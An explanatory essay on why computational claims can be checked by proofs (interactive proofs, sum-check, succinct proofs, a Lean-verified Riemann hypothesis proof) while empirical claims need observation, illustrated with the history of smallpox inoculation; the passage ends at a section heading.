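# Verifying computations and verifying claims about the world: why they differ and what this means for delegating inquiry

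## Checking a claim and delegating an inquiry

To verify a claim is to find out whether it is true without taking the word of the person who makes it. Some claims can be verified by calculation alone. For example, multiplying 83 by 97 gives 8,051, which shows that 8,051 is composite, meaning that it is the product of two smaller whole numbers. Verifying that a drug lowers blood pressure requires giving it to patients and measuring the effect. Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much work problems require, has a detailed account of the first kind of verification, while statistics and experimental method address the second. The difference matters most to people who pay others to find things out, because they have to take an answer on trust if they cannot check it.

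### The farmer and the king

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, described the buyer's problem in *What Money Cannot Buy*, his 2020 essay on the forum LessWrong. His main example concerns two people who faced smallpox in 1774. Benjamin Jesty, an English dairy farmer, scratched pus from a cow with cowpox into the arms of his wife and two sons, and none of them caught smallpox. Louis XV of France died of it, despite having a state treasury and some of the most respected doctors in Europe. Wentworth argues that no sum would have saved the king. If Louis had offered a bounty, a crowd of faith healers and snake-oil sellers would have come forward along with Jesty, and the king could not have told which of them to believe. *When Money Is Abundant, Knowledge Is The Real Wealth*, Wentworth's follow-up from the same year, argues that presidents have the same problem, because although some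 people probably know which orders would raise GDP, a president cannot pick them out from the millions who wrongly think they know.

*Who invented vaccination?* (Jesty and Williams, 2011) confirms the core of Wentworth's account but describes a messier history. Jesty knew that two of his dairymaids had caught cowpox and had later nursed relatives with smallpox without falling ill. His own herd was healthy, so he walked his family six miles to a farm with an infected cow and inoculated them with a darning needle. His wife's arm became badly infected, and the doctor promised to get her through only "if I can", whereas Wentworth says all three patients quickly got over mild symptoms. The neighbours were outraged and the family moved away. Good evidence that the method had worked came much later, in 1789, when a doctor inoculated both sons with smallpox and neither reacted. One of the sons, Robert,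 repeated the test in public in London in 1805.

So there was very little for Louis XV to buy. Pead (2011), in *Benjamin Jesty*, dates Jesty's cowpox experiment to the spring of 1774, and Louis died on 10 May. The medical men who had heard about cowpox weren't trying to sell it either. John Fewster, a surgeon-apothecary in Gloucestershire, gave a paper on the subject in London in 1765 but never published it. He continued to practise variolation, the older method of scratching smallpox matter into the skin, because he thought it worked well enough.

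He had a point. According to Jesty and Williams, careful variolation killed about 2% of patients, while natural smallpox killed 20 to 50%, and Louis could have afforded the procedure. *Fire with Fire*, a history of smallpox inoculation in the eighteenth century, reports that he had reputedly survived smallpox as a child, which would have made protection seem pointless. When he fell ill, his physicians called in a member of the Sutton family, the best-known inoculators in England, but far too late. History News Network recounts that his successor, Louis XVI, learned from this and had himself and his two brothers inoculated on 18 June.

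The French had also tried to settle the value of variolation by asking experts. In 1763 the Parlement of Paris banned the practice until the faculties of medicine and theology had ruled on it. The medical faculty set up a committee of twelve, six from each side, and sent questionnaires to physicians across Europe. Most of the replies were cautiously favourable, but the committee split and issued two opposing reports. *Fire with Fire* attributes part of the difficulty to "details of cases that were hard to verify". Wentworth's argument therefore holds only in a narrower form. The king could have bought protection, but nothing anyone could have told him in 1774 would have singled out cowpox. Whether a royal trial could have done so is a harder question.

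### The exchange in the comments

In a comment on the essay, a reader who teaches complexity theory wrote that computer scientists usually expect checking an answer to be easier than finding one. Wentworth replied that a closer analogy might be the *interactive proof*, in which a verifier who can make random choices questions an untrusted prover and then accepts or rejects the prover's claim. He already had in mind questioning several supposed experts separately, so that they cannot coordinate their stories. The reader suggested that such protocols could, in theory, even convince a client that a system is secure or that a car design is beautiful.

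Wentworth then had second thoughts. The claim that nobody has heard of a milkmaid catching smallpox after cowpox is about the world, and the claim that a car is ugly is about human taste. Both differ from a computation, he wrote, because checking a computation doesn't require anyone to "go look at anything in the physical world". He did not rule out real-world uses of interactive proofs but had no clear example. The reader offered one in which a colour-blind person learns that two balls differ in colour.

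### Two kinds of claim

The *verifier* wants to know whether a claim is true but does not trust its source, the *prover*. The prover may know or compute far more than the verifier, and may lie. A checking procedure has *completeness* if the verifier accepts a true claim with high probability when the prover supports it honestly. It has *soundness* if the verifier accepts a false claim only with low probability, whatever the prover says.

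*Arthur-Merlin Proofs* (Bun, 2023) gives the formal version. If a claim is true, some prover can make the verifier accept with probability at least 2/3, and if it is false, no prover can raise that probability above 1/3. A verifier who repeats the exchange 250 times with fresh coins and takes the majority result errs less than once in a million. The exact thresholds therefore matter less than the requirement that the second condition, soundness, hold against every possible liar, including those whose tricks nobody has thought of yet. The first condition, completeness, needs only one honest strategy that works.

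With a *computational claim*, the verifier already has the input that determines the answer. For "8,051 is composite", the input is the number itself. The prover sends the factors 83 and 97, and the verifier multiplies them to check. An honest prover can always pass this check, but a prover who claims that 8,053, a prime, is composite has no factors to send that would pass. Walfish and Blumberg's *Verifying computations without reexecuting them* extends the idea to any claim of the form "this program, run on this input, gives this output". The verifier needs to know only the program, the claimed output, and either the input or a short fingerprint of it.

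An *empirical claim* depends on a state of the world that the verifier's present information does not determine. The claim "this drug lowers blood pressure", for example, depends on what happens in the bodies of people who take it. To check such a claim, the verifier needs an *observation*, which here means any information that reaches the verifier from the world by a route the prover does not control. If the prover is the drug's manufacturer, measuring patients oneself counts, as do hospital records that the manufacturer cannot influence, but a spreadsheet from the manufacturer does not, however detailed it is. Anyone who has the spreadsheet can check the computational claim that the treated column averages eight points lower than the other one, but whether those columns describe real patients is still an empirical question.

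### What the asymmetry is not

The asymmetry here is that one kind of claim can be checked from what the verifier already has, while the other needs observation. This differs from the gap between finding an answer and checking it, though the two are easy to confuse. Wei uses almost the same name for that gap in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, and gives as examples a Sudoku, which is slow to solve but trivial to check, and a website such as Instagram, which takes years to build but moments to try out. Cook (2024) gives the standard mathematical example in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*: recovering two 1,000-digit primes from their product is practically impossible, but checking a proposed pair takes a split second.

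But a Sudoku solution can be checked on paper, while checking the website requires somebody to load the page and see what it does, so Wei's examples fall on both sides of Wentworth's line. Many computational claims also have no obvious shortcut for checking them, and the natural way to check a long sum is to do the sum. Even factoring 8,051 is a poor example of a hard search. Trial division by primes fails 22 times before it reaches 83, but anyone who notices that 8,051 is 90² − 7² has both factors immediately. The claim is equally computational whether or not anyone notices this shortcut.

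The older philosophical distinction between *a priori* and *a posteriori* knowledge looks closer to Wentworth's. Knowledge is a priori if reasoning alone can justify it and a posteriori if it rests on experience. The two distinctions often divide claims the same way, but Wentworth's depends on who is checking the claim and what data they have. For example, the claim that the blood-pressure readings in a certain file average 131 is a posteriori, because the readings were measured from people. Yet it is a computational claim for a verifier who has the file and an empirical one for someone who doesn't. Many mathematical truths are also a priori in principle, even though a particular verifier could not check them in a lifetime.

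Checking a computation can leave more doubt than checking a claim about the world, so the two do not differ simply in how certain they are. A lying prover cannot fool someone who multiplies 83 by 97 themselves, but most of the interesting methods for checking computations leave some chance of being fooled. Thaler (2022), in *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge*, describes interactive proofs as allowing a tiny but nonzero probability that an invalid proof passes. Related methods, called arguments, allow convincing "proofs" of false statements to exist, as long as finding one would take an exorbitant amount of computing. By contrast, people at the French court on 11 May 1774 could be sure from observation that Louis XV was dead.

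The two kinds of verification do differ in how a verifier reduces the remaining doubt. The error in an interactive proof comes from the verifier's own random coin flips, so more flips reduce it, whereas the error in a drug trial comes from variation between patients, and reducing it takes more patients.

### What a check costs

Checking a claim can take computing time, observations or human attention, and reducing one does not necessarily reduce the others. Complexity theory mostly measures computing time. *Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2017) studies a client who hands a computation to a server. The server does a feasible amount of work and then proves interactively that its result is right. The client's work grows only slightly faster than the length of the input, however long the computation takes.

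Testing the drug mainly requires observations, and computing time hardly matters. Suppose that patients' blood pressures vary with a standard deviation of 15 points and that the drug truly lowers pressure by 5. The textbook formula for comparing two groups then gives about 140 patients per group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level. In the terms above, the trial's completeness is 80%. Its soundness error, the chance of declaring that a useless drug lowers blood pressure, is 2.5%, because the other half of the 5% covers false findings that the drug raises it. If the true effect is half as large, the trial needs four times as many patients, around 565 per group, and a faster computer does not reduce that number.

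Human attention is the easiest of these requirements to overlook, because it can be the bottleneck even when the verifier has all the relevant information. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike, an AI alignment researcher, gives the example of a large code base written by a language model. The reader has all the code, but people are bad at finding subtle bugs in it. If a second model points to a suspicious line, deciding whether that line contains a bug is much easier than finding the line was. The second model saves the reader attention without adding any facts about the outside world. Empirical checks also require attention. A client with an honest trial report still has to notice if the researchers measured twenty outcomes and reported the one that came out well.

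### Relying on the product

Delegation is *verification-based* when the buyer relies on checking the product and does not need to trust the seller. The buyer of a factorisation can accept the factors 83 and 97 from a professor or a known fraud, since the buyer can check them by multiplying. Wentworth noticed this during the exchange and considered it a limit on the analogy, because interactive proofs separate true claims from false ones but do not separate real experts from fake ones. This limit does not matter to a buyer who only wants the answer.

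Most delegation relies on assumptions rather than proof. Walfish and Blumberg describe the usual ways of trusting a rented computer, which resemble the ways people trust hired experts. A client can run the same job on several machines, much like asking for a second opinion, but this assumes that the machines fail independently. Checking a small sample of the results catches errors only if they are fairly common. Relying on trusted hardware, like relying on a doctor's medical licence, requires trusting whoever vouches for it. A proof that the computation was done correctly needs few such assumptions, because it either passes the check or fails.

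A second opinion can be weak evidence because it may come from the same source as the first, as happened in the early correspondence about cowpox. The London physician George Pearson, a rival of the vaccination pioneer Edward Jenner, had letters from a Dr Pulteney and a Mr Drew about a farmer, in all likelihood Jesty, who had inoculated his family from a cow. In April 1802 a third man, W. Dolling, wrote to Pearson that the letters concerned the same farmer and that he had told both correspondents the story. Pearson therefore had only one source, and Dolling was unsure of the year, which he thought was 1786 or earlier. *The Evidence Relative to Dr. Jenner's Petition* prints Dolling's letter.

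After smallpox ravaged her family in 1767, Maria Theresa of Austria relied on both expert testimony and direct checks before having the imperial family variolated. *Fire with Fire* relates that she first trusted the word of others, when her ambassador in London obtained a testimonial from leading British physicians and recruited the Dutch doctor Jan Ingenhousz. Through the summer of 1768, Ingenhousz then inoculated groups of charity children, who bore the risk, in a house near the Schönbrunn Palace. The empress and her son Joseph II let him treat the imperial family only after the results satisfied them. These trials provided observations that no letter could have replaced, but a summer was only long enough to see whether the children came through the procedure. Anton de Haen of the Vienna Medical School had asked in 1757 whether inoculation protected people for life, and on that question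 the empress still had to take somebody's word.

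## How a computation can be checked without repeating it

Maria Theresa would have had to wait decades to learn whether inoculation protected people for life, whereas anyone who doubts a computation can repeat it. But doing so defeats the purpose of delegating the work, so a check is useful only if it takes much less work than the original computation.

### Certificates

A *certificate* is a message that lets the verifier check a computational claim with less work than finding the answer. For example, the factors 83 and 97 are a certificate that 8,051 is composite. To show that 8,053 is prime, a prover can send the number 2 together with the prime factors of 8,052, which are 2, 3, 11 and 61. The verifier raises 2 to various powers and keeps only the remainder after dividing by 8,053. The 8,052nd power leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 8,052 by each of its prime factors gives the exponents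 4,026, 2,684, 732 and 132, and these powers leave other remainders. By a theorem of the nineteenth-century mathematician Édouard Lucas, only a prime can produce this pattern. Each power takes about a dozen squarings and a few extra multiplications. Certificates of this kind stay short even for primes with hundreds of digits, where trial division is infeasible.

In complexity theory, *NP* is the class of yes-or-no questions whose "yes" answers all have certificates that are quick to check. "Quick" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question, such as its square or cube. For example, "can a van visit these 200 addresses in under 300 kilometres?" is in NP, because a suitable route is a certificate. Most researchers believe that some questions in NP have no quick method of solution, which would make checking a certificate for them easier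 than finding the answer.

NP certificates have two limitations. If the van can't make the trip, nobody knows of a short message that would always prove it. And, as Walfish and Blumberg point out, a verifier has to read the whole certificate. For the claim that a program ran for a week and printed 17, the obvious certificate is a record of every step, and reading it takes about as much work as running the program.

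### The Riemann hypothesis in Lean

A mathematical proof is also a certificate if a machine can check it without judgement. In a *formal proof*, every step follows from earlier ones by an explicit rule. *Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026) describes the most popular system for writing such proofs, in which a small trusted program, the kernel, checks the proofs so that nobody needs to trust the proofs themselves.

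The largest test so far came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than humans have ever written, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. There was no ordinary paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

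A day later, the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives their reasons under four headings, which Torres traces to questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted the week before:

- The formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis.
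- The code compiles.
- The code proves exactly that statement. To confirm this, the community put Mathlib's own statement in a separate file, and two independent tools compared it with the theorem that Alpöge's code proves.
- The proof is valid. Several checkers accepted it, working on an exported copy that could not run any malicious code hidden in the original files.

Machines did nearly all of this, but people had to judge the first point, which concerns the *specification*, the formal statement that a proof is about, as opposed to what people wanted to know. Here the specification is a single line stating that wherever the function is zero, apart from the negative even numbers, the real part of the input is 1/2. That line depends on Mathlib's definition of the function, and experts in number theory and in Lean had vetted both the line and the definition.

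The check took little computing time for a proof of this size. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) gives the size of the exported proof as 61.6 gigabytes. The fastest checker, con-leche, accepted it in 3 minutes 15 seconds using 64 processor threads, which is at most about three and a half hours on a single thread. Another checker, nanoda, took 27 minutes 42 seconds on 80 threads. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a much shorter version of the proof, about 76,000 lines long. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that six checkers accepted this version in a five-hour run, and that Rubinstein's own checks of the original had also passed.

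Understanding AI concludes that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers have unnoticed bugs. A faulty specification could also make it wrong, though this is unlikely for such a well-studied statement. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* adds that a bug in one checker is unlikely to recur in a checker written in a different language. That is mostly right, but errors do recur. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public contest for proof checkers, includes 97 invalid proofs that a checker should reject. Lean's official checker and nanoda reject all of them, but six other entrants accept the same invalid proof. Agreement between checkers is therefore weaker evidence if they share a design. The checker Con-leche guards against such errors with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, assuming that standard set theory is sound.

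### Catching a false sum with random questions

A Lean checker still reads the whole proof. To do less work, a verifier has to ask the prover unpredictable questions. The basic method is the *sum-check protocol*, which lets a prover convince a verifier of the value of a very long sum. Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan devised it around 1990.

A prover makes a claim about the sum of the polynomial g(x, y) = x + 2xy over the four inputs where x and y are each 0 or 1. All arithmetic is done modulo 97, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 97. The four values are 0, 0, 1 and 3, so the true sum is 4. This sum is easy to compute directly, but the same steps work for a polynomial in 50 variables, where the sum has more than a quadrillion terms.

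The prover first sums g over y only, keeping x as a variable X. Since g(X, 0) = X and g(X, 1) = 3X, the result is 4X. The verifier checks that the values of 4X at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed total of 4. The verifier then picks a random number from 0 to 96, say 10, and computes 4 × 10 = 40. The claim about four terms becomes a claim about two, namely that g(10, 0) + g(10, 1) = 40.

Next the prover sends g(10, Y), which is 10 + 20Y. Its values at 0 and 1 are 10 and 30, which add up to the required 40. The verifier picks a second random number, say 7, and substitutes it for Y to get 150, or 53 modulo 97. Finally, the verifier computes g(10, 7) directly. This also gives 150, so it accepts.

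Now suppose the prover claims the sum is 5. The honest message 4X would fail the first check, so the prover has to send something else, such as 5X. The table compares the two runs.

| Step | Honest prover, claiming 4 | Lying prover, claiming 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prover's first message | 4X | 5X |
| Values at 0 and 1 | 0 + 4 = 4 | 0 + 5 = 5 |
| Value at the random number 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Prover's second message | 10 + 20Y | 10 + 30Y |
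| Values at 0 and 1 | 10 + 30 = 40 | 10 + 40 = 50 |
| Value at the random number 7 | 53 | 220, or 26 modulo 97 |
| g(10, 7), computed by the verifier | 53: accept | 53: reject |

The lying prover could have escaped detection only by luck. The verifier accepts only straight-line polynomials here, and two different straight lines agree at one point at most. The lines 5X and 4X agree only at 0, so if the verifier had picked 0 in the first round, the false claim would have become a true one, and the prover could have answered honestly from then on. The chance of this is at most 1 in 97. Otherwise the prover enters the second round with a false claim and must again send a wrong line, which agrees with the right one at no more than one of the 97 points. The chance of escape over both rounds is therefore at most 2/97, or about 2%, whatever the prover sends.

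A larger prime makes this chance negligible. If the polynomial has 50 variables and is linear in each, and the prime is 2⁶¹ − 1, a lying prover escapes detection less than once in ten million billion attempts. The verifier does 50 short rounds and evaluates the polynomial once.

This check works only if the prover doesn't know the random numbers in advance. A prover who knew that the first one would be 10 could be certain of getting the false claim accepted by sending 55X + 72. Its values at 0 and 1 add up to 199, which is 5 modulo 97, and its value at 10 is 622, which is 40 modulo 97, the correct value.

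### From sums to almost any question

Sum-check applies to logic as well as arithmetic, because logical formulas can be turned into polynomials. True becomes 1, false becomes 0, "and" becomes multiplication, and "not x" becomes 1 − x. For example, "x and not y" becomes x(1 − y), which equals 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false. Adding up the polynomial over all inputs of 0s and 1s counts the ways to make the formula true. A sum of zero means that there are none, so a prover can use sum-check to show that a formula cannot be satisfied. Nobody knows of short certificates for claims of this kind.

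Adi Shamir soon extended the method to every question in *PSPACE*, the class of questions that a computer can answer with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. One such question is whether the player to move can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex. A complete winning strategy needs a reply to every line of play, so it can be far too long to read, but a verifier can become convinced that one exists by asking a moderate number of random questions. Researchers already knew that interactive proofs with a quick verifier can't settle any question outside PSPACE. The class of questions that such proofs can settle is called *IP*, so the two results together show that IP = PSPACE.

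The theorem limits only the verifier's work. In the early protocols, the prover's work grew exponentially, so those protocols were useless to someone renting a computer. The 2017 paper by Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum on delegated computation, which first appeared in 2008, mattered because the prover in its protocol does only a feasible amount of work.

### Short proofs of long computations

In a *probabilistically checkable proof*, the prover rewrites the record of a computation so that the verifier can check it by reading a few random places. Walfish and Blumberg note that three bits are enough in principle. A test that reads so little has a substantial chance of missing an error, but the verifier can repeat it to reduce that chance.

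A record of a billion steps might contain just one error, which a random sample would almost certainly miss. The rewriting solves this by spreading every error across the whole proof. Suppose the record consists of the numbers 3 and 5. The prover finds the straight line that equals 3 at x = 0 and 5 at x = 1, which is 3 + 2x, and writes out its values at all 97 points. If the second number should have been 6, the correct line is 3 + 3x, and the two lists differ at 96 of the 97 points. Comparing them at one random point will almost certainly reveal the error. A real verifier doesn't have the correct list, so practical schemes add tests of whether the values fit together and obey the rules of the computation.

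The rewritten record is longer than the original, and too long for the verifier to receive. If the verifier asks only for particular entries, the prover could make up each one to suit the request. Walfish and Blumberg describe a solution in which the prover first commits to the whole record, for example by sending a short cryptographic fingerprint of it. After that, the prover can't change an entry without being caught unless it breaks the cryptography.

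The prover can also work without questions from a verifier. In the example above, a fingerprint of the message 4X could replace the random choice of 10, since the prover cannot control the fingerprint. With only 97 possible values, a liar could try different messages until one gave a value that let a false claim pass, so real systems use far larger numbers. The result is a single short message, called a *succinct proof*, that anyone can check at any time.

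Proofs now take far less time and storage than they did in the first designs. According to Walfish and Blumberg, those designs would have taken thousands of years to produce and check a proof, and would have needed more bits of storage than there are atoms in the universe. By the time of their survey, in the mid-2010s, the best provers took 10 to 100 times as long as the plain computation, but only for computations with a very regular structure. In a scheme that Jens Groth published in 2016 and that is still widely used, a proof is about 200 bytes long and takes a few milliseconds to check, regardless of how long the computation was.

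Proving that an ordinary program ran correctly still often takes many thousands of times as much computation as running it. The main use so far has been in blockchains, where many computers would otherwise have to repeat the same work. In 2025, provers with dozens of high-end graphics cards proved most blocks of Ethereum transactions within the 12 seconds between blocks. An ordinary computer can run the transactions in such a block in under a second. Some prototypes also run Lean's proof checker inside a system of this kind, so that a verifier could confirm a huge formal proof without reading it.

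### Claims with no cheap check

These methods require a prover who is willing and able to do extra work. Someone who receives only the answer to a week-long computation usually has no better way to check it than to run the computation again. The extra work may also be impractical if the original computation already uses all of the prover's machines.

Since IP = PSPACE, no interactive proof with a quick verifier can settle a question that requires more memory than PSPACE allows. One such question is whether two search patterns match exactly the same texts, if the patterns may include an instruction to repeat a part twice. Wentworth's idea of questioning several experts separately would help somewhat. A verifier who questions two provers that can't communicate can check claims whose certificates are exponentially long, which is probably more than a verifier can check with one prover. But as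 far as anyone knows, two provers still aren't enough to settle the question about search patterns.

Wentworth later argued that verification is not in general easier than generation. In his view, people who expect checking to be easier are thinking of NP, which by definition contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. His counterexample concerns programs that halt, meaning that they eventually stop. Such a program is trivial to write, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell whether an arbitrary program halts. Running a program that halts will eventually confirm that it does, but a program still running after a year might stop later or run forever.

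Several readers replied that this compares two different tasks, because the writer can choose an easy program while the checker must handle every possible one. One gave a simpler example. Anyone can multiply two large primes, but confirming that the result is the product of exactly two primes is very hard. Yet the person who made the number knows the factors and can supply them, just as the seller of a program can include a proof that it halts. Such a proof may only need to show that a counter goes down by one on each pass and that the loop ends at zero. A buyer can reject any program whose proof is missing or too hard to follow.

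With the best choice of proof system, checking an answer is never harder than finding one, because the verifier can always ignore the prover and use whatever method exists for finding answers. But this is of little use to someone who delegated the computation to avoid that work.

Wentworth answered that the difficulty comes from adversaries. A verifier has to be right about whatever they are given, and a dishonest seller will look for a case that fools them. His main opponent replied that deceptions are usually easy to recognise once someone points them out. He cited contests in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and lay readers can quickly understand the trick once it is explained. But another commenter observed that confirming a reported bug is much easier than confirming that no bugs remain.

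The replies seem right when the buyer can specify the form of the answer and reject any answer without a certificate. This is how the Lean community could accept 17 million lines from a source it didn't need to trust. Wentworth is right when the buyer has to judge whatever is delivered, such as a large program without a proof.

### Kempe's proof and human readers

Proofs written for people leave out steps that the reader is supposed to fill in, and readers can fill them in wrongly. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions always differ. Mathematicians accepted it for eleven years, until Percy Heawood found a fatal flaw. Kempe's proof swaps colours along two chains of regions at once, and Heawood drew a map on which one swap spoils the other. The four-colour theorem is still true, and Georges Gonthier completed a formal,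 machine-checked proof of it in 2005.

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) collect many cases of mistaken proofs. In 1945, for instance, Hans Rademacher thought he had disproved the Riemann hypothesis, and *Time* announced it. They also describe two groups of topologists, one American and one Japanese, who proved contradictory results and exchanged proofs, but neither could find the other's mistake. They conclude that mathematicians come to trust a theorem through a social process of retelling, using and generalising it. They argue that formal verifications of software could never earn such trust because nobody can really read them.

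The events of November 2026 count against that prediction, at least in mathematics. The Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a day, although nobody had read it. On the day Alpöge released it, another mathematician announced a 940-page draft proof of the hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, written by hand in the traditional way. According to Torres, readers using AI models reported problems in Masullo's draft within hours. But De Millo and his co-authors were writing about software, where the specification can be as long and confusing as the program, whereas the Riemann hypothesis fits on one line. They were also right that checking a proof is not the same as understanding it. Rubinstein's guide to Alpöge's proof, a 265-page working draft, still assumes thirteen hypotheses without proving them.

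Heawood found the flaw in Kempe's published argument using only what Kempe's first readers already had, without measurements or other new information about the world. In that respect his refutation resembles multiplying 83 by 97, or running con-leche for three minutes on 64 threads. Checking a computation can take almost no work or more than anyone can do, but it requires only the input, whatever the prover has sent, and a person or computer that calculates correctly. It is debatable whether relying on a computer is itself a kind of observation.

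## Why an empirical claim cannot be established by messages alone

For an empirical claim, the verifier has no input that determines whether the claim is true. A short argument shows that messages from a prover can't make up for this, whatever the verifier asks.

### Two worlds that look the same

Suppose that early in 1774 a farmer writes to Louis XV that cowpox protects people from smallpox. In world A the farmer is right. In world B cowpox gives no protection and the farmer is a fraud. The king has never seen a case of cowpox, so his own observations don't help him tell the two worlds apart. The argument that letters can't help him either runs as follows:

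1. The claim is true in world A and false in world B.
2. The verifier's own observations are equally likely in both worlds.
3. A liar in world B can send whatever an honest prover would send in world A, including answers to follow-up questions.
4. The verifier therefore accepts the claim equally often in both worlds.

Completeness requires that an honest farmer in world A persuade the king at least two-thirds of the time. But then the fraud in world B persuades him just as often, and soundness allows that at most one-third of the time. The king can protect himself from the fraud only by turning away the honest farmer equally often. The fraud doesn't need to know what world A is like, because soundness has to hold against every possible liar, including one who says the right words by luck.

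Random questions defeated the lying prover in the sum-check protocol, but they don't help the king. The prover who claimed that the polynomial added up to 5 had no honest answers to copy, because it adds up to 4 in every possible world. But the fraud can answer any question about cowpox just as an honest farmer in world A would.

The argument fails for computational claims because no two worlds share the input and differ in the answer. Before checking, a verifier may have no idea whether 8,053 is prime, but it isn't composite in any world, so there is no honest proof that it is composite for a liar to copy. The argument therefore doesn't rule out a test that honest provers pass and liars fail, though such a test may take a lot of computation, as the question about search patterns showed.

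Peer review of scientific papers relies largely on messages. Szabo (2026), in *How to build reproducibility into scientific publishing*, points out that reviewers do not repeat the experiments and usually do not reanalyse the data. They judge whether the manuscript seems plausible and consistent. That can catch faulty arithmetic and careless fabrication, because those leave errors in the message itself. But a careful fabricator can write the paper that an honest laboratory would have written if the effect were real.

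### Possible ways out

Background knowledge can rule out one of the two worlds. Suppose a verifier knows the laws of motion and the current positions and velocities of the Earth, Moon and Sun. In every world that fits this knowledge, the Moon will cover the Sun on 2 August 2027. The claim that it will do so is therefore computational for this verifier, and a prover can help by doing the calculations. The knowledge itself, however, came from centuries of observation.

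In *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, DeBardeleben (2026) imagines machines that do nearly all the scientific work possible on a computer better and more cheaply than people. Such machines might get far more out of old measurements, and their simulations could rule out many ideas before anyone tests them in a laboratory. But they could not supply a measurement that nobody has made. In terms of the two worlds, they could work out more exactly which worlds fit the data, but not which of those is the real one.

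Background knowledge can also make a claim probable without settling it. If the king knew that most farmers who write to him are honest, he could reasonably believe the letter. But he would be taking the farmer's word, and dishonest people would soon learn to pose as farmers.

Some messages cannot be faked because producing them requires sensing something the verifier has secretly changed, as in the example of the colour-blind person and the two balls. Penalties can also discourage lying. The argument shows only that a liar could succeed, and a prover with a reputation or a large deposit at stake may well tell the truth. But a penalty deters lying only if someone might later discover the lie, which for an empirical claim requires an observation.

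Questioning several provers separately, as Wentworth proposed, helps less with empirical claims than with computations. It can expose liars who have not agreed on a story. But provers who never communicate can still all answer as if the same imaginary world were real, and soundness has to hold against them too. Canonne, Polgar and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of Statistical Properties*, consider a customer who wants to check a dataset before paying for it. They note that if the claim is that all outcomes are equally likely, the minimum number of observations the customer needs with one prover still applies with several.

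### How many observations a test needs

In practice, the verifier's observations usually differ a little between the two worlds. The *total variation distance* measures this as the largest difference between the worlds in the probability of any one event. It runs from 0, when each observation is as likely in one world as in the other, to 1, when the observations always reveal which world is real.

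A verifier can make two mistakes, rejecting the claim in world A and accepting it in world B. For any test, the probabilities of these mistakes add up to at least 1 minus the total variation distance. Suppose the verifier accepts with probability *a* in world A and *b* in world B. The error probabilities are then 1 − *a* and *b*, which add up to 1 − (*a* − *b*). Since "the verifier accepts" is an event, *a* − *b* can't be larger than the total variation distance. Messages don't change this if the liar in world B copies the honest prover in world A, because the messages then depend on the verifier's questions in the same way in both worlds. If the distance is 0, the errors add up to at least 1, so the verifier can do no better than tossing a coin.

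A coin also illustrates the bound. Suppose a verifier wants to know whether a coin lands heads with probability 0.5 or 0.6. After one toss the total variation distance is 0.1, so the two error probabilities add up to at least 90%. One of the best available rules is to answer "0.6" after heads and "0.5" after tails, which is wrong half the time with the fair coin and 40% of the time with the biased one. More tosses increase the distance. The table gives the smallest possible sum of the two error probabilities for this coin and for one that lands heads with probability 0.5 or 0.51.

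| Tosses | 0.5 or 0.6 | 0.5 or 0.51 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99% |
| 10 | 74% | 98% |
| 100 | 31% | 92% |
| 265 | 10% | 87% |
| 27,000 | almost 0% | 10% |

A verifier who accepts a 5% chance of error each way therefore needs about 265 tosses to tell 0.5 from 0.6, and answers "0.6" if 146 or more are heads. A fair coin gives 132.5 heads on average and the biased one 159, and the count typically varies by about 8 in either direction, so the two ranges barely overlap. Telling 0.5 from 0.51 takes about 27,000 tosses. That is about a hundred times as many for a difference ten times smaller, because the gap between the expected counts grows in proportion to the number of tosses, while the random variation grows only with its square root. At three seconds a toss, the first test takes 13 minutes and the second more than 22 hours.

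A prover who knows the coin's true bias can't shorten either test by stating it, because a liar with the other coin could make the same statement.

### Black swans and white swans

The number of observations needed to establish a claim also depends on its logical form. A single sighting proves that there is a black swan, as long as the observer can recognise a swan, but no number of white swans proves that all swans are white, because the next one might be black. Karl Popper built his philosophy of science on this asymmetry in 1934. He argued that scientific laws are universal claims, like the one about all swans, so observation can refute them but never prove them.

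Finding the one black swan may still take a long time. Europeans knew only white swans until 1697, when a Dutch expedition under Willem de Vlamingh saw black ones in western Australia. Someone who already knew about them could have saved the Dutch the search by telling them where to look, and the Dutch could have checked by going there.

A verifier who can't prove that all swans are white can still put an upper bound on the share of exceptions. If 1% of swans were not white, a random sample of 300 would contain no exceptions only about 5% of the time. Seeing 300 white swans therefore gives about 95% confidence that fewer than 1% are any other colour. But this works only if the sample is random. Europeans had seen far more than 300 white swans before 1697, but their sightings did not include Australia, where black swans live.

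Claims about probabilities, such as the ones about the coin, can be neither proved nor refuted. Either coin can produce any sequence of heads and tails, so more tosses only make one of the two explanations less and less believable.

### The milkmaids

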